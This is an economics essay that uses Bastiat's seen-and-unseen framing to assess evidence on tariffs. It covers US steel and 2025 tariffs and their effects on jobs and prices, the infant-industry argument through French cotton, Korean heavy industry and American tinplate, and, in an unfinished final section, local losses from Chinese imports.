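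A tractor maker in Iowa that uses foreign steel pays the tariff through its importer. If it uses only American steel, it still pays more, because American mills can raise their prices when foreign steel becomes more expensive. A German rival pays neither increase, so it can undercut the Iowa firm abroad and, unless the United States also puts a tariff on tractors, in Iowa too.

EconoFact's *Steel Tariffs and U.S. Jobs Revisited* (2020) counts more than 12 million jobs in industries that use steel. Almost 2 million are in industries where steel makes up at least 5% of inputs, such as car parts, household appliances and farm machinery. These downstream industries are easier to see than Bastiat's shoemaker, since each firm knows what it pays for steel, and hundreds of companies filed nearly 100,000 requests for exemptions. The administration noticed the problem too, and in January 2020 it announced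 further tariffs on nails, tacks and parts for cars and tractors, saying that imports of these goods were eroding "the customer base" of American steel and aluminium producers.

Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to measure the gains and the losses together. Flaaen and Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, gave each manufacturing industry three scores:

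- Protection is the share of American purchases of its product that consisted of newly taxed imports.
- Input cost is the share of its costs that went on newly taxed imports.
- Retaliation is the share of its output that it exported to countries that had put new tariffs on it.

Many industries scored high on more than one of these measures. Newly taxed imports had supplied 19% of the American market for rolled aluminium, so the tariffs gave its makers a good deal of protection. But these makers also buy aluminium, and newly taxed imports accounted for 17.6% of their costs.

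Flaaen and Pierce then followed monthly employment in 76 industries until August 2019 and compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after the tariffs. They removed each industry's earlier trend because some industries had already been growing faster than others. The 2019 figures below show how employment changes when an industry moves from low exposure (the 25th percentile) to high exposure (the 75th). The later column comes from slides by Flaaen and Pierce (2025) with the same title.

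| Effect on manufacturing employment | 2019 paper | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from imports | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Dearer inputs | −1.1% | −1.8% |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.7% | −1.0% |
| Total (with rounding) | −1.4% | −2.6%, or about 320,000 jobs |

The gain from protection is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. The losses are clearer. The update finds that industries whose inputs became more expensive hired fewer people, but there was no clear rise in the number of workers leaving them. The loss consisted mostly of jobs that firms never offered, which makes it unseen in Bastiat's sense, since no particular worker could attribute it to the tariff. In industries that lost export sales to retaliation, however, more workers left.

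The counties whose industries got the most protection were usually also the most exposed to higher input costs. Unemployment rose more where input costs rose more, which suggests that other local employers did not quickly hire the workers who had lost their jobs. Bastiat assumed that workers and money would get together "eventually", but the data cover only about a year and a half after the steel tariff began, too short a period to show whether this happened.

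Oddly, employment fell without a detectable fall in output. Flaaen and Pierce think this happened because manufacturers had record backlogs of orders when the tariffs began and could keep their factories busy by working through them.

The job total is less certain than the comparison of industries behind it, because that comparison, like the county studies of disasters, misses any effect that all industries share. The true loss is larger if uncertainty about trade policy held back hiring everywhere, and smaller if people whom tractor makers did not hire found work in less exposed industries. Flaaen and Pierce say that their estimates leave out such general equilibrium effects.

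### What a steel job costs

Flaaen and Pierce estimate that the steel and aluminium tariffs alone, by raising metal prices, left manufacturing with 0.6% fewer jobs by mid-2019 than it would otherwise have had. EconoFact, which reports the estimate, calculates that this is about 75,000 jobs, not counting the effects of retaliation. Steelmaking had about 1,000 more jobs in November 2019 than in March 2018.

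The 75,000 figure compares employment with what it would have been without the tariffs, while the 1,000 figure only counts jobs added in steelmaking. Steelmaking might have shrunk without the tariff, as EconoFact acknowledges, so the figures don't show that the tariffs destroyed 75 jobs for each one they created. The steel tariff could have saved several thousand jobs and still have eliminated far more.

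Estimates of how much the tariff raised American steel prices differ widely. EconoFact reports that about half of the 25% tariff showed up in domestic steel prices. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency that studies trade, estimated in March 2023 that the tariff raised US steel prices by only 2.4% on average from 2018 to 2021. Many countries were exempt for some or all of that period. For a firm that spends 5% of its budget on steel, costs would rise by about 0.6% under the first estimate and about 0.1% under the second. A loss of 75,000 jobs is more plausible under the first estimate.

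The US International Trade Commission found that the steel tariff hurt steel users. The tariff cut imports of the affected steel by 24% and raised American steel output by less than 2%. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes the tariffs, the Commission estimated that aluminium output rose by $1.3 billion a year, while the steel and aluminium tariffs reduced output in 33 downstream industries by $3.4 billion a year.

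The cost to buyers can also be divided by the number of jobs saved. Durante, in *How the Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Harmed the Economy*, cites a Peterson Institute estimate of roughly $650,000 per steel job saved. This is many times what a steelworker earns, so buyers could have paid the same workers directly and kept most of the money. As the corrected iron ledger shows, a cost to buyers differs from a loss to the country. In this case, some of what buyers paid went to steel companies as profit and some to the Treasury as tariff revenue.

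In March 2025 the administration ended the country exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs, and in June it raised both rates to 50%. Doubling the estimated effects of the 2018 steel tariff would not give the effect of the new rate, because the earlier tariff had more exemptions and drew different retaliation. The effect on prices is clearer. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) found that American producers raised their prices when their imported inputs became more expensive in 2025. The result hardly changed when the analysis left out the tariffs on metals and vehicles, so it does not depend on steel alone. The study does not cover employment.

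Flaaen and Pierce calculate that the aluminium industry is the most exposed to a tariff on Canada. Imports from Canada make up almost 20% of its costs.

### The steelmakers' case, and Bastiat's test

Supporters of the tariffs read the same USITC report differently. Coalition for Prosperous America's *USITC Report Shows Tariffs Boosted U.S. Production* stresses that output rose in all twelve protected industries the Commission studied. The metal tariffs raised downstream prices by only 0.2%. The coalition thinks new investment in steel probably created about 20,000 direct jobs. Alliance for American Manufacturing's *AAM Statement* objects that the Commission could not include such investment in its estimates.

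The complaint about investment is fair, because a steel mill takes years to build and Flaaen and Pierce's data stop in August 2019. They say that protection might do more for employment in the long run, once firms have rearranged their supply chains. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the Commission also warned that its report did not assess the whole economy and could not show whether the tariffs produced a net benefit.

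The claimed 20,000 jobs, like the critics' numbers, must be compared with what would have happened without the tariffs. Some of the mills might have been built anyway, and an efficient new mill can put an old one out of business. EconoFact adds that new technology lets steel companies produce more with fewer workers, which limits how many jobs any recovery in steel can bring. The 0.2% price rise is a hidden cost, spread across a large part of manufacturing. It is too small for any buyer to complain about, yet the Commission estimated that it came with $3.4 billion a year in lost output.

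National security is a better argument, and it is the one written into the law. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that "threaten to impair" national security. A country that cannot make steel may not be able to replace ships and tanks in a long war. Market prices don't reflect this risk, because a builder choosing the cheapest girder has no reason to consider the country's ability to fight.

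Bastiat's test for soldiers also applies to tariffs. His chapter on public works states it more generally, saying that if a bridge is useful, its supporters need only argue from its usefulness. By this test a steel tariff is justified if the country needs the extra steelmaking capacity, the tariff secures it, and the security is worth what steel users give up, with steelworkers' wages counted as a cost.

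The steel tariff does not do very well on this test. Output rose by less than 2% under the 25% rate, which is little extra capacity, although keeping open mills that would otherwise have closed may matter more. The tariff also covered Canada and the European Union, whose steel the American military would probably want. EconoFact lists military vehicles among the products that use a lot of steel, so the tariff makes some of the army's own equipment more expensive. If the armed forces need particular mills, the government could subsidise them, and Congress could then compare the cost with other defence spending in the budget. Congress might never approve the money, which a defender could cite as a reason for a tariff, but it would be as much a reason to doubt that Congress thinks the mills are worth the cost.

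EconoFact objects that tariffs do not address the industry's largest problem, excess global steelmaking capacity. Presidents Bush and Obama tried to reduce it through international talks, and the first Trump administration initially criticised those talks but later pursued them too.

### Washing machines and dryers

The washing-machine tariffs of February 2018 show how a tariff can raise the price of things it does not tax. Flaaen and Pierce summarise a study of them by Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot. Earlier American duties had applied only to washing machines from China, so manufacturers moved production to Thailand and Vietnam, and American factories gained little. The 2018 tariffs covered nearly all countries. The same manufacturers then moved a good deal of production to the United States, but shop prices rose substantially.

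Dryers also became more expensive, although the government had not taxed them. Many people buy a washer and dryer as a matching pair, so sellers can split the price increase between the two. A researcher who looked only at washing machine prices would miss part of the increase buyers paid. Looking only at imports would also miss part of it if American manufacturers took the opportunity to raise their prices.

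Whirlpool, the American manufacturer, expected to benefit from the tariffs. According to Marginal Revolution's *Tariffs Hurt Manufacturing* (2024), it was dismayed when the steel and aluminium tariffs raised the cost of its materials. Flaaen and Pierce rank household appliances among the ten industries most affected on all three measures. Newly taxed imports made up 18% of the American market for appliances and 4.4% of the industry's costs, and foreign retaliation affected 4.7% of its output.

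### What the law says and what importers pay

The tariffs of 2025 were far broader. Amiti and colleagues calculate that the average statutory rate, the one set by law, rose from about 3% in January 2025 to a peak of about 16% in September. The administration used three main legal powers:

- It imposed most of the country-wide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for national emergencies. They included the "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025, which started at 10% for nearly every country.
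- It taxed steel, aluminium, cars, copper, timber and several other products under Section 232.
- It kept earlier tariffs on China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which concerns unfair foreign trade practices.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs. The administration replaced the tariffs it had based on that law with a 10% surcharge on all imports under Section 122 of the 1974 act. Such a surcharge can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it. The ruling concerned only the emergency law, so the 50% rate on steel under Section 232 stayed in force and Section 301 remained available.

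Importers pay much less than the statutory rates suggest. In February 2026 the average statutory rate was about 13%, but the government collected about 8.5% of the value of imports. At the end of 2025 the collected rate was 9.4%, still the highest in decades, according to Fortune (2026). Forecasts based on the announced rates therefore started from a rate that was too high.

Part of the gap between the statutory and collected rates comes from exemptions. Most goods from Canada and Mexico, for example, enter duty-free under a trade agreement, and firms can reclaim some duties or postpone them by keeping goods in special warehouses. The rest comes from importers moving away from the most heavily taxed countries and products. The collected rate reflects this shift, but the statutory average is based on the trade pattern of 2022.

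This second part makes the collected rate a poor measure of the burden. Suppose an importer used to buy Chinese lamps for $100. A new 30% tariff would add $30, so he switches to Vietnamese lamps that cost $110 and carry a 10% tariff. He now pays $121, which is $21 more than before. Customs collects $11 of that increase, and the other $10 appears in no government account. The ban on Belgian iron in Bastiat's example is the extreme case, since it would have stopped the trade completely and collected nothing.

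### From the border to the shop

Amiti and colleagues followed the 2025 tariffs through three stages to find out who paid them. An importer's choice of supplier also affects the duty paid, so at each stage they used only the changes in duties that could be explained by changes in the law.

They first measured the price of imports at the border, including duty. Over twelve months, a 10% duty raised the price of imported consumer goods by about 9%, so foreign sellers bore only about a tenth of the tariff. The data therefore show little price-cutting like that of the Belgian who drops his price to eight francs. The USITC also found almost complete pass-through at the border for the earlier tariffs. By contrast, Cavallo, Gopinath and two co-authors found that American exporters cut their prices on goods that faced retaliatory tariffs.

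Tariffs can also raise the price of goods made in the United States, in two ways. First, they make imported materials and parts more expensive. These make up 18% of variable costs in the average consumer-goods industry, and Amiti and colleagues estimate that a 10% duty on them raises producers' prices by about 2.6%. Second, tariffs reduce competition from imports. Where imports have 34% of the market, the average for these industries, a 10% duty on competing imports lets American firms raise their prices by about 0.7%.

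At the last stage, retail, consumer prices rose by 0.56% when the price of goods before they reached retailers rose by 1%. Shops probably did not absorb the difference. Amiti and colleagues note that about half of a retail price pays for transport, wholesaling and retailing, and that a tariff on the goods need not raise those costs. If a shop buys a toy for $50 and sells it for $100, a $5 increase raises the shop's cost by 10%, but passing on the full $5 raises the retail price by only 5%.

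They then combined the stages in an example of a one-year, 10% tariff on all imports. The tariff raises the pre-retail price of imported consumer goods by about 9%. Their results imply that imports make up about a third of the goods in question, so the average pre-retail price rises by about 3%, and 56% of that is 1.7%. The two effects on American-made goods add 0.9 percentage points.

| How a 10% tariff raises consumer goods prices | Percentage points after 12 months |
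|---|---|
| Imported consumer goods cost more | 1.69 |
| American producers pay more for imported inputs | 0.77 |
| American producers face less competition | 0.17 |
| Total (with rounding) | 2.64 |

The total is the study's main result, a pass-through of about 26%. This means that the prices of all consumer goods, most of them not imported, rise by about a quarter of the tariff rate. The figure is not the share of the tariff that consumers pay, so it is compatible with Americans paying 90% of the tariff.

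About 36% of the rise comes from goods made in the United States. Buyers of these goods are like the Frenchman in the iron example who never bought Belgian iron but buys nails from a French nailmaker. Little of the extra money they pay goes to the treasury. Import prices rose within a month of a tariff, but the effect on American-made goods took nine to twelve months to build up and more than doubled between the sixth month and the twelfth. Much of it had therefore not yet appeared in prices by the summer of 2025.

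This is the least certain part of the result. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 1.45 to 4.38 points. The estimate for input costs is especially imprecise, and it implies that producers raised their prices by more than their costs rose. When the economists used all industries instead of only those that make consumer goods, they found a smaller effect of input costs and hardly any effect of weaker competition. With those estimates, American-made goods would add about 0.55 points instead of 0.9.

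The whole calculation is also a partial equilibrium result. It compares goods more exposed to tariffs with goods less exposed, so it cannot detect anything that moves all prices together, such as a change in interest rates, wages or the value of the dollar. The dollar fell by an average of 8% in the year to February 2026, and the method cannot show how much of that fall the tariffs caused. Economists often expect a tariff to strengthen the dollar instead, which would make imports cheaper and offset some of the tax.

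With this caution, Amiti and colleagues estimate that the actual tariffs had raised the prices of the goods they studied about 2.2% by February 2026. Those prices rose 2.0% over the year and would have fallen slightly without the tariffs. The goods make up a fifth of the consumer price index, so the effect on the whole index is about 0.4 percentage points, not counting anything else that tariffs make more expensive.

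Neil Mehrotra and Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve disagree because they found only a weak link between how exposed a category of goods was to tariffs and how much its prices had changed by December 2025. Amiti and colleagues reply that a single comparison of total price changes can confuse the effects of tariffs with older trends, which their monthly data remove. They also argue that some of the increases had not yet reached the shops by December, which is persuasive given how slowly the prices of American-made goods moved.

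Data on individual products support the larger effect. Alberto Cavallo, Paola Llamas and Franco Vazquez tracked retail prices and found a short-run pass-through of 24%. This is close to the other study's 26% partly by luck, because the two studies cover different goods and lengths of time. But shop prices rose by a modest fraction of the tariff rate in both studies, which used different data.

### What households gave up

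A price index measures what people pay for the things they buy, but not what they go without, such as Bonhomme's book. *Paying More and Buying Less* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, uses the shopping records of 126,448 American households from January 2024 to December 2025. The households sent in paper receipts or linked their email and store accounts, so the records include both prices and quantities. The study compares categories of goods that were more exposed to the tariffs with those that were less exposed.

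Prices rose by 15% to 20% of the increase in tariffs, which is close to the other estimates. In a category with average exposure to the tariffs, prices rose by 1% to 2% and spending, adjusted for prices, fell by about 4%. The August 2026 revision of *Paying More and Buying Less* finds that spending fell by about three times as much as prices rose, and that non-essential goods were the only ones households bought less of.

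Bonhomme, by contrast, needs his iron, so he pays the higher price and gives up something else. Many poorer households did much the same, since most of what they bought was hard to do without. Middle-income households had more choice and cut back on non-essentials. A survey of about 21,000 of the households suggests that worry played a part, because those who cut back most tended to have said they were concerned about tariffs. The economists found no sign of a simpler explanation, that people had stocked up before prices rose.

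The money that households did not spend on these goods may have gone to less exposed goods, services or savings. The study does not show which, because it compares categories with one another and its records cover only about a fifth of consumer spending. Restaurants may have gained what the toy shops lost, or the money may have sat idle in the bank, like Bonhomme's six francs in the drawer.

In the May version, higher prices cost low-income households about 0.19% of their income, or $57 for a family with $30,000 a year, and high-income households about 0.02%. Fortune reports a much larger Tax Foundation estimate for the 2025 tariffs, $1,000 for the average household. The Tax Foundation treats the tariffs as a tax on the whole economy, including machinery and materials that no household buys directly, while Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler count only the higher prices of the goods in their records.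 Their figures leave out most of the cost, but the visible part they measure took more than nine times as large a share of income from poorer households as from richer ones.

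## French cotton and Korean heavy industry: can protection build an industry?

The ban on Belgian iron in Bastiat's example would also have an unseen benefit if it gave the French mine owner time to learn to produce iron more cheaply than the Belgians. Buyers would pay more at first, but France would gain an industry it would otherwise have lacked. Without the ban, people wouldn't notice that this industry was missing, so they can overlook the gain as easily as the shoemaker's loss.

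This is the infant-industry argument, which Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, and the German economist Friedrich List made famous. Economists have generally accepted it in principle for two centuries, according to Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*

The argument starts from the fact that some skills come only from practice. A spinner with a full set of drawings still has to learn how to keep the thread from breaking. A new industry therefore has high costs, and as long as foreign firms sell cheaply, it never gets the practice that would lower its costs.

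That alone does not justify protection. If a firm's early losses will lead to larger profits later, it can borrow to cover them. The case for protection depends on other firms benefiting from what the first one learns. Workers leave for rival firms, and competitors copy whatever works. The first firm bears the early losses, but competition pushes the price down before the firm can recover them. Each firm would therefore rather wait for another to go first, much as Boston's landowners waited for their neighbours to rebuild.

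### Mill's test and Bastable's

John Stuart Mill accepted temporary protection in 1848, provided that the industry would eventually survive without it. Charles Bastable thought this condition too weak. His addition, which the economist Arvind Panagariya dates to 1887 in The 1991 Project's *Episode 2*, was that the later gains must exceed the cost of protection:

Σ Gₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ > Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

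Cₜ is what protection costs the country in year *t*, Gₜ is what the country gains that year from having the industry, and *r* is the interest rate. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ makes distant gains count for less, because money spent today could have earned interest instead.

Suppose a bundle of British yarn costs 10 francs. French mills need 12 francs to make one, but after five years of practice they will need only 9. For every bundle it buys each year, France loses 2 francs a year for five years and then gains 1 franc a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, the test gives these results:

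| French cost after five years | Cost of protection today | Value of later gains today | Bastable's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 francs | 8.66 francs | 15.67 francs | Passes |
| 9.50 francs | 8.66 francs | 7.84 francs | Fails |

The mills that cut their cost to 9.50 francs pass Mill's test, because they can undersell the British without help, but France would still have been better off if it had kept buying British yarn.

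The example leaves out people who stop buying yarn when it costs 12 francs. Economists usually prefer a subsidy to a tariff for this reason, as Melitz explains. If the government pays the mills 2 francs a bundle, they get the same help and buyers still pay 10 francs, although a poor government may struggle to raise the money. A tariff also does little for the pioneer in particular, since it raises the price imitators receive just as much. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), a post on the pseudonymous economic history blog Pseudoerasmus, traces this criticism to a 1969 article by the economist Robert Baldwin.

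### Napoleon's accidental experiment

Governments usually have reasons for choosing which industries to protect, so a protected industry that later succeeds might have done so anyway. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found a case in which nobody chose the industry. In late 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of Europe to British goods to weaken Britain. He had no wish to help French cotton spinners, who depended on imported raw cotton, and he offered a million francs for a machine that would spin flax instead.

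Britain and France had similar cotton industries in the mid-eighteenth century. British inventors then mechanised spinning, and by 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, while France had 900. Britain banned the export of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French industrial spies could obtain drawings, but not the knowledge that people pick up only by doing the work, which Juhász calls "tacit knowledge" in the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018).

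The blockade kept British yarn out of northern France far better than out of the south. French forces guarded the Empire's own coast well, so smugglers had to bring goods in through other countries. In the north, they worked from the island of Heligoland and the Swedish port of Gothenburg, and Napoleon could close the coast opposite them whenever he had troops to spare. In the south, the British navy controlled the Mediterranean from Gibraltar and Malta. After Spain rose against French rule in 1808, smugglers could also carry goods over the Pyrenees.

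Juhász used a shipping newspaper, *Lloyd's List*, to work out the routes, and counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land because shipping was cheaper. By this measure, the average distance between London and a French department (an administrative district) rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. The increase was largest in the north-west and smallest in the south-east, so the blockade worked like a tariff with a different rate in each department.

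Between 1803 and 1812 the number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. The two departments with the most spindles were near Lyon at the start of this period, but by 1812 two departments on the English Channel had overtaken them. Much of the south stagnated, and mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. In a 2015 draft of the study, Juhász compares departments at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the increase in distance from London. The larger increase predicts more spindles per person, by about as much as the average department had in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which had less trade with Britain to lose, show no such pattern, so a general boom in the north is an unlikely explanation.

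The old trade routes reopened after 1815, but the north kept its lead. For each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Spinning almost disappeared from the south. The original machines wore out in about ten years, so they cannot explain the north's lasting lead. The departments that the blockade had favoured still had higher industrial value added per person in 1860, but by 1896 the difference was no longer detectable. The sizes of these long-run effects are rough, because the change in distance predicts only moderately well where the mills were in 1812.

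### What the blockade cost

Weavers and their customers paid for the spinners' learning through higher prices. In Eure, a northern department, ordinary machine-spun yarn cost two to three times what it had cost in London before the blockade. Some of the difference came from raw cotton, which the war had also made more expensive.

Juhász does not add up these costs, and her comparison of regions misses any loss they all shared, as do the comparisons of American counties after disasters. Southern spinning later declined, and if northern mills used their head start to take customers from southern ones, her comparison counts part of the south's loss as a gain from protection. O'Rourke (2006), in *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, studied the welfare effects of the wars as a whole but made little attempt to separate out those of the blockade. This evidence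 therefore does not establish whether French cotton passed Bastable's test.

Mill's test is also hard to apply, because France never removed the protection. According to Pseudoerasmus, France banned British cotton and wool textiles until 1860 and then taxed them at 20% to 30%. Some French firms could compete abroad, since cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports by 1828. But in the late 1850s a French spinning worker produced about 40% as much as a British one, and French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more than British, even though French wages were more than a third lower.

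Pseudoerasmus suspects the long ban helped keep the industry backward. Juhász replied that without the blockade it is hard to see how France would have moved into factory production so early. Both could be right, because a few years of isolation may have started the industry and 45 years of bans may then have spared it the need to improve. The blockade is good evidence that temporary protection can create a lasting industry, but much weaker evidence that France gained overall.

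### South Korea's heavy industry drive

Between 1973 and 1979, South Korea's government deliberately promoted heavy and chemical industries, including steel, shipbuilding and petrochemicals, largely by steering cheap credit to them. Using newly assembled data, Lane (2025) found in *Manufacturing Revolutions* that the targeted industries expanded and became more competitive internationally. The benefits outlasted the policies, which is close to what Mill's test requires.

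Lane also found that the industries that bought the targeted products gained too. American firms that use steel, by contrast, have been worse off since 2018. The method of support probably explains much of the difference, because a cheap loan helps a steelmaker expand and sell for less, whereas a tariff lets it charge more.

The timing makes it less likely that the government simply chose industries that were about to take off anyway, since they had no particular reason to do so in 1973. But cheap credit has an opportunity cost, because a bank that lends to a shipyard has less to lend to a shoe factory. If the shoe factory then grows more slowly, the shipyard also looks more successful by comparison. To apply Bastable's test, a researcher would have to estimate what the rest of the economy could have done with the same loans.

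Pseudoerasmus argues that South Korea used high prices at home to help pay for expensive plants, but that its own market was too small for the strategy to work without exports to a country like the United States, which did not insist that South Korea open its market in return. A country that copied the policy today might not be able to export on such terms.

### Tinplate and the American tariffs before 1914

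American tinplate looks like a clear success for protection. Tinplate is thin iron or steel sheet coated with tin, and it was used for food cans, oil drums and roofs. In 1864 the Treasury misread a comma in the tariff law and gave tinplate a low duty. For most of the next 25 years the United States bought nearly all its tinplate from Wales. The McKinley tariff of 1890 raised the duty from about 30% to over 70%. By 1899 American firms had almost 90% of the market, and by about 1910 their tinplate was cheaper than Britain's and the country was a net exporter.

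Irwin (2000), in *Did Late-Nineteenth-Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?*, estimated how prices, duties and the cost of iron affected whether American firms made tinplate, then used those estimates to work out what would have happened without the McKinley duty. He found that the industry would have emerged about ten years later than it did. It "would have come about anyway", he told a radio interviewer in Central Florida Public Media's *President McKinley implemented steep tariffs to protect industry* (2025).

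The price of iron was the main obstacle to making tinplate in the United States. Through most of the 1880s, iron bars cost about 70% more there than in Britain, partly because of American iron tariffs. Tinplate became worth making once the two prices converged. Learning from experience mattered little, since doubling the industry's total past output cut its costs by only about 2%. American firms could also hire Welsh workers who already knew the trade. Irwin estimates that the country would have had a tinplate industry for most of the late nineteenth century if it had let in iron at the British price. The iron tariff had held back tinplate makers by raising the price of their material, and Congress compensated them with a tariff on tinplate.

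A head start is worth much less than a permanent gain. Suppose the French mills in the yarn example would have cut their cost to 9 francs after ten years without any help. Protection then accounts only for the savings in years six to ten, which are worth 3.39 francs today, against a cost of 8.66. Tinplate also failed Bastable's test, though it passed Mill's. Irwin's rough calculation put the net loss at about $10 million to $30 million between 1891 and 1900, in 1891 dollars.

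Klein and Meissner (2024), in *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, looked at manufacturing as a whole, using data on about 80 industries between 1870 and 1909. Successful industries may have been better at lobbying for tariffs, which would make tariffs look more useful than they were. Klein and Meissner got around this by using the fact that many duties were fixed sums per unit. A duty of 50 cents a pound is a 50% tax on a good that costs $1 a pound, but if the foreign price falls to 80 cents, it becomes a 62.5% tax without any decision by Congress.

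When tariffs rose in this way, output per worker fell. Industries gained firms and workers, but the average establishment became smaller, probably because protection let less productive firms enter the market. The size of the effect is hard to believe, since it implies that cutting the average tariff from 31% to about 18.5% would have raised output per worker by more than half. A simple comparison of tariffs and productivity gives an effect about one-thirteenth as large. Klein and Meissner think that lobbying by productive industries explains the gap. Both methods show a negative effect, and its direction is more reliable than either estimate of its size.

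The young industries of the time, such as chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment, were an exception. In these industries, higher tariffs went with higher output per worker, as the infant-industry argument predicts. But the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and these industries produced only 6% to 8% of manufacturing output.

Sweden turned to protection unexpectedly in 1887, when the free traders lost their majority in parliament because of a tax scandal. Potrafke, Ruthardt and Wüthrich (2020), in *Protectionism and economic growth*, compared Sweden with a weighted combination of other countries and found no evidence that the new tariffs affected its growth. This is evidence against a large effect in either direction, though the success of a single industry could be too small to show up in national income.

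### Choosing the infants

Bastiat's method can account for learning. He wrote that bad first effects often lead to good later ones, as with thrift, and an infant industry that passes Bastable's test is an example. His calculation for iron omits learning only because it covers a single purchase at a fixed cost. But people in other trades learn too, so his question about the forgone alternative still applies. If the ban on Belgian iron moves workers from millinery to mining, France gains what the miners learn but loses what the milliners would have learned. Supporters of infant-industry protection therefore have to show that the protected industry produces more learning, or spreads it more widely, than the industries that shrink to make room for it.

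A government would have to know in advance whether an industry will pass Bastable's test. According to Melitz, that depends on how far and how quickly costs can fall, and on how readily buyers will accept the domestic product in place of the foreign one. Before an industry exists, the people who know most about this are usually the ones asking for protection. Klein and Meissner found no sign that Congress had a strategy for choosing industries before 1914. Its members traded votes for each other's tariffs, so the American record is better evidence of what happens when politicians set tariffs this way than of what happens when a government applies the tests carefully.

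Canada may have chosen better industries to protect. *Protectionism in One Country*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Canada's 1879 tariffs succeeded because they favoured industries whose products were close substitutes for imports, so buyers gave up little by switching. Output and productivity rose quickly, and prices fell. Klein and Meissner also cite research by Harris, Keay and Lewis that found that productivity grew faster in the industries the tariffs targeted.

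Juhász told the American Economic Association that the infant-industry argument "really only" works for countries behind the technological frontier. She finds it hard to believe that American steelmakers are uncompetitive because they have had no chance to learn.

Governments also have to stop protecting an industry once it has grown up, and by then it has more workers and more money to resist with. Melitz sees an advantage in a quota, a limit on the quantity of imports, because buyers want fewer imports as domestic costs fall, and the limit gradually stops mattering without a vote to remove it. Congress tried a deadline for tinplate. Under the 1890 law, the duty would end in 1897 unless American output had reached a third of imports in one of the previous six years. The industry met the target easily, but it did so with the tariff in place, which didn't show that it could survive without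 one, as Mill's test requires.

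## Chinese imports and American towns: the losses from open trade

If the French parliament in Bastiat's example lifted its ban on Belgian iron, Bonhomme could buy his book and the milliner would get her order back, but the mine owner would dismiss the men he had hired. Bastiat expected such men to find other work, because the money that used to pay them would now pay somebody else. The growth of Chinese exports after 1990 severely tested this expectation in the United States.

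Annual American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, *The China Syndrome*, 2013). China was moving from central planning to a market economy, and in 2001 it joined the World Trade Organization. Economists expected cheaper goods, a gain for the country as a whole and somewhat lower relative pay for low-wage workers. They expected little lasting damage in particular places because they assumed workers would move to other industries or towns.

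In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) write that the local damage surprised economists and policymakers, although there had been clues. Earlier research had found that people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to have permanently lower earnings, and that less-educated workers seldom left declining areas.

The people of a furniture town can see that the factory has closed. But nearly everyone missed how long the damage would last, and how many young people would never get the factory jobs they would otherwise have taken.

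### Measuring a town's exposure

The 2013 study divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which people travel to work. No record shows which towns lose business to a shipment of Chinese chairs, so the economists allocated imports according to where Americans made the same goods:

exposure of area *i* = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in area *i* who make product *j*, Lⱼ is the number who make it nationally, ΔMⱼ is the rise in imports of it from China, and Lᵢ is the area's total number of workers. Suppose furniture imports rise by $1 billion and the country has 500,000 furniture workers. An area with 2,000 of them has 0.4% of the industry's workers, so the formula assigns it $4 million of the imports. If the area has 10,000 workers in all, its exposure is $400 per worker.

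Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product. In a housing boom, people buy more Chinese furniture and American furniture makers hire too, which makes the imports look less harmful. To remove this effect, the economists used an instrument, a variable that predicts imports but should not otherwise affect local jobs. They took the growth of Chinese exports of the same products to eight other rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia, and divided it among American areas according to each area's industry mix ten years earlier. An American housing boom should not make the Japanese buy more Chinese chairs, but a Chinese chair factory that becomes more productive will sell more in both countries. The estimated effect on manufacturing jobs was more than three times as large with the instrument as without it.

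The method would mislead if something other than Chinese competition, such as automation, was destroying the same industries in every rich country. Autor and his co-authors could not rule this out. But the areas later hurt most by Chinese imports had not lost manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s, so a long-running decline is unlikely to explain their later losses.

### What happened to jobs and wages

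Between 2000 and 2007, an area at the 75th percentile of exposure faced about $1,000 more in new imports per worker than an area at the 25th. The 2013 study estimated the effects of an extra $1,000 in imports per worker over ten years.

| Outcome in the area | Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Adults working in manufacturing | −0.60 percentage points |
| Adults working elsewhere | −0.18 points (not clearly different from zero) |
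| Adults unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Adults neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly earnings | about −0.8% |
| Household wage income per working-age adult | −$549 a year |

Other local employers did not hire the workers factories no longer needed, and there was no clear sign that people moved away. Most of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work.

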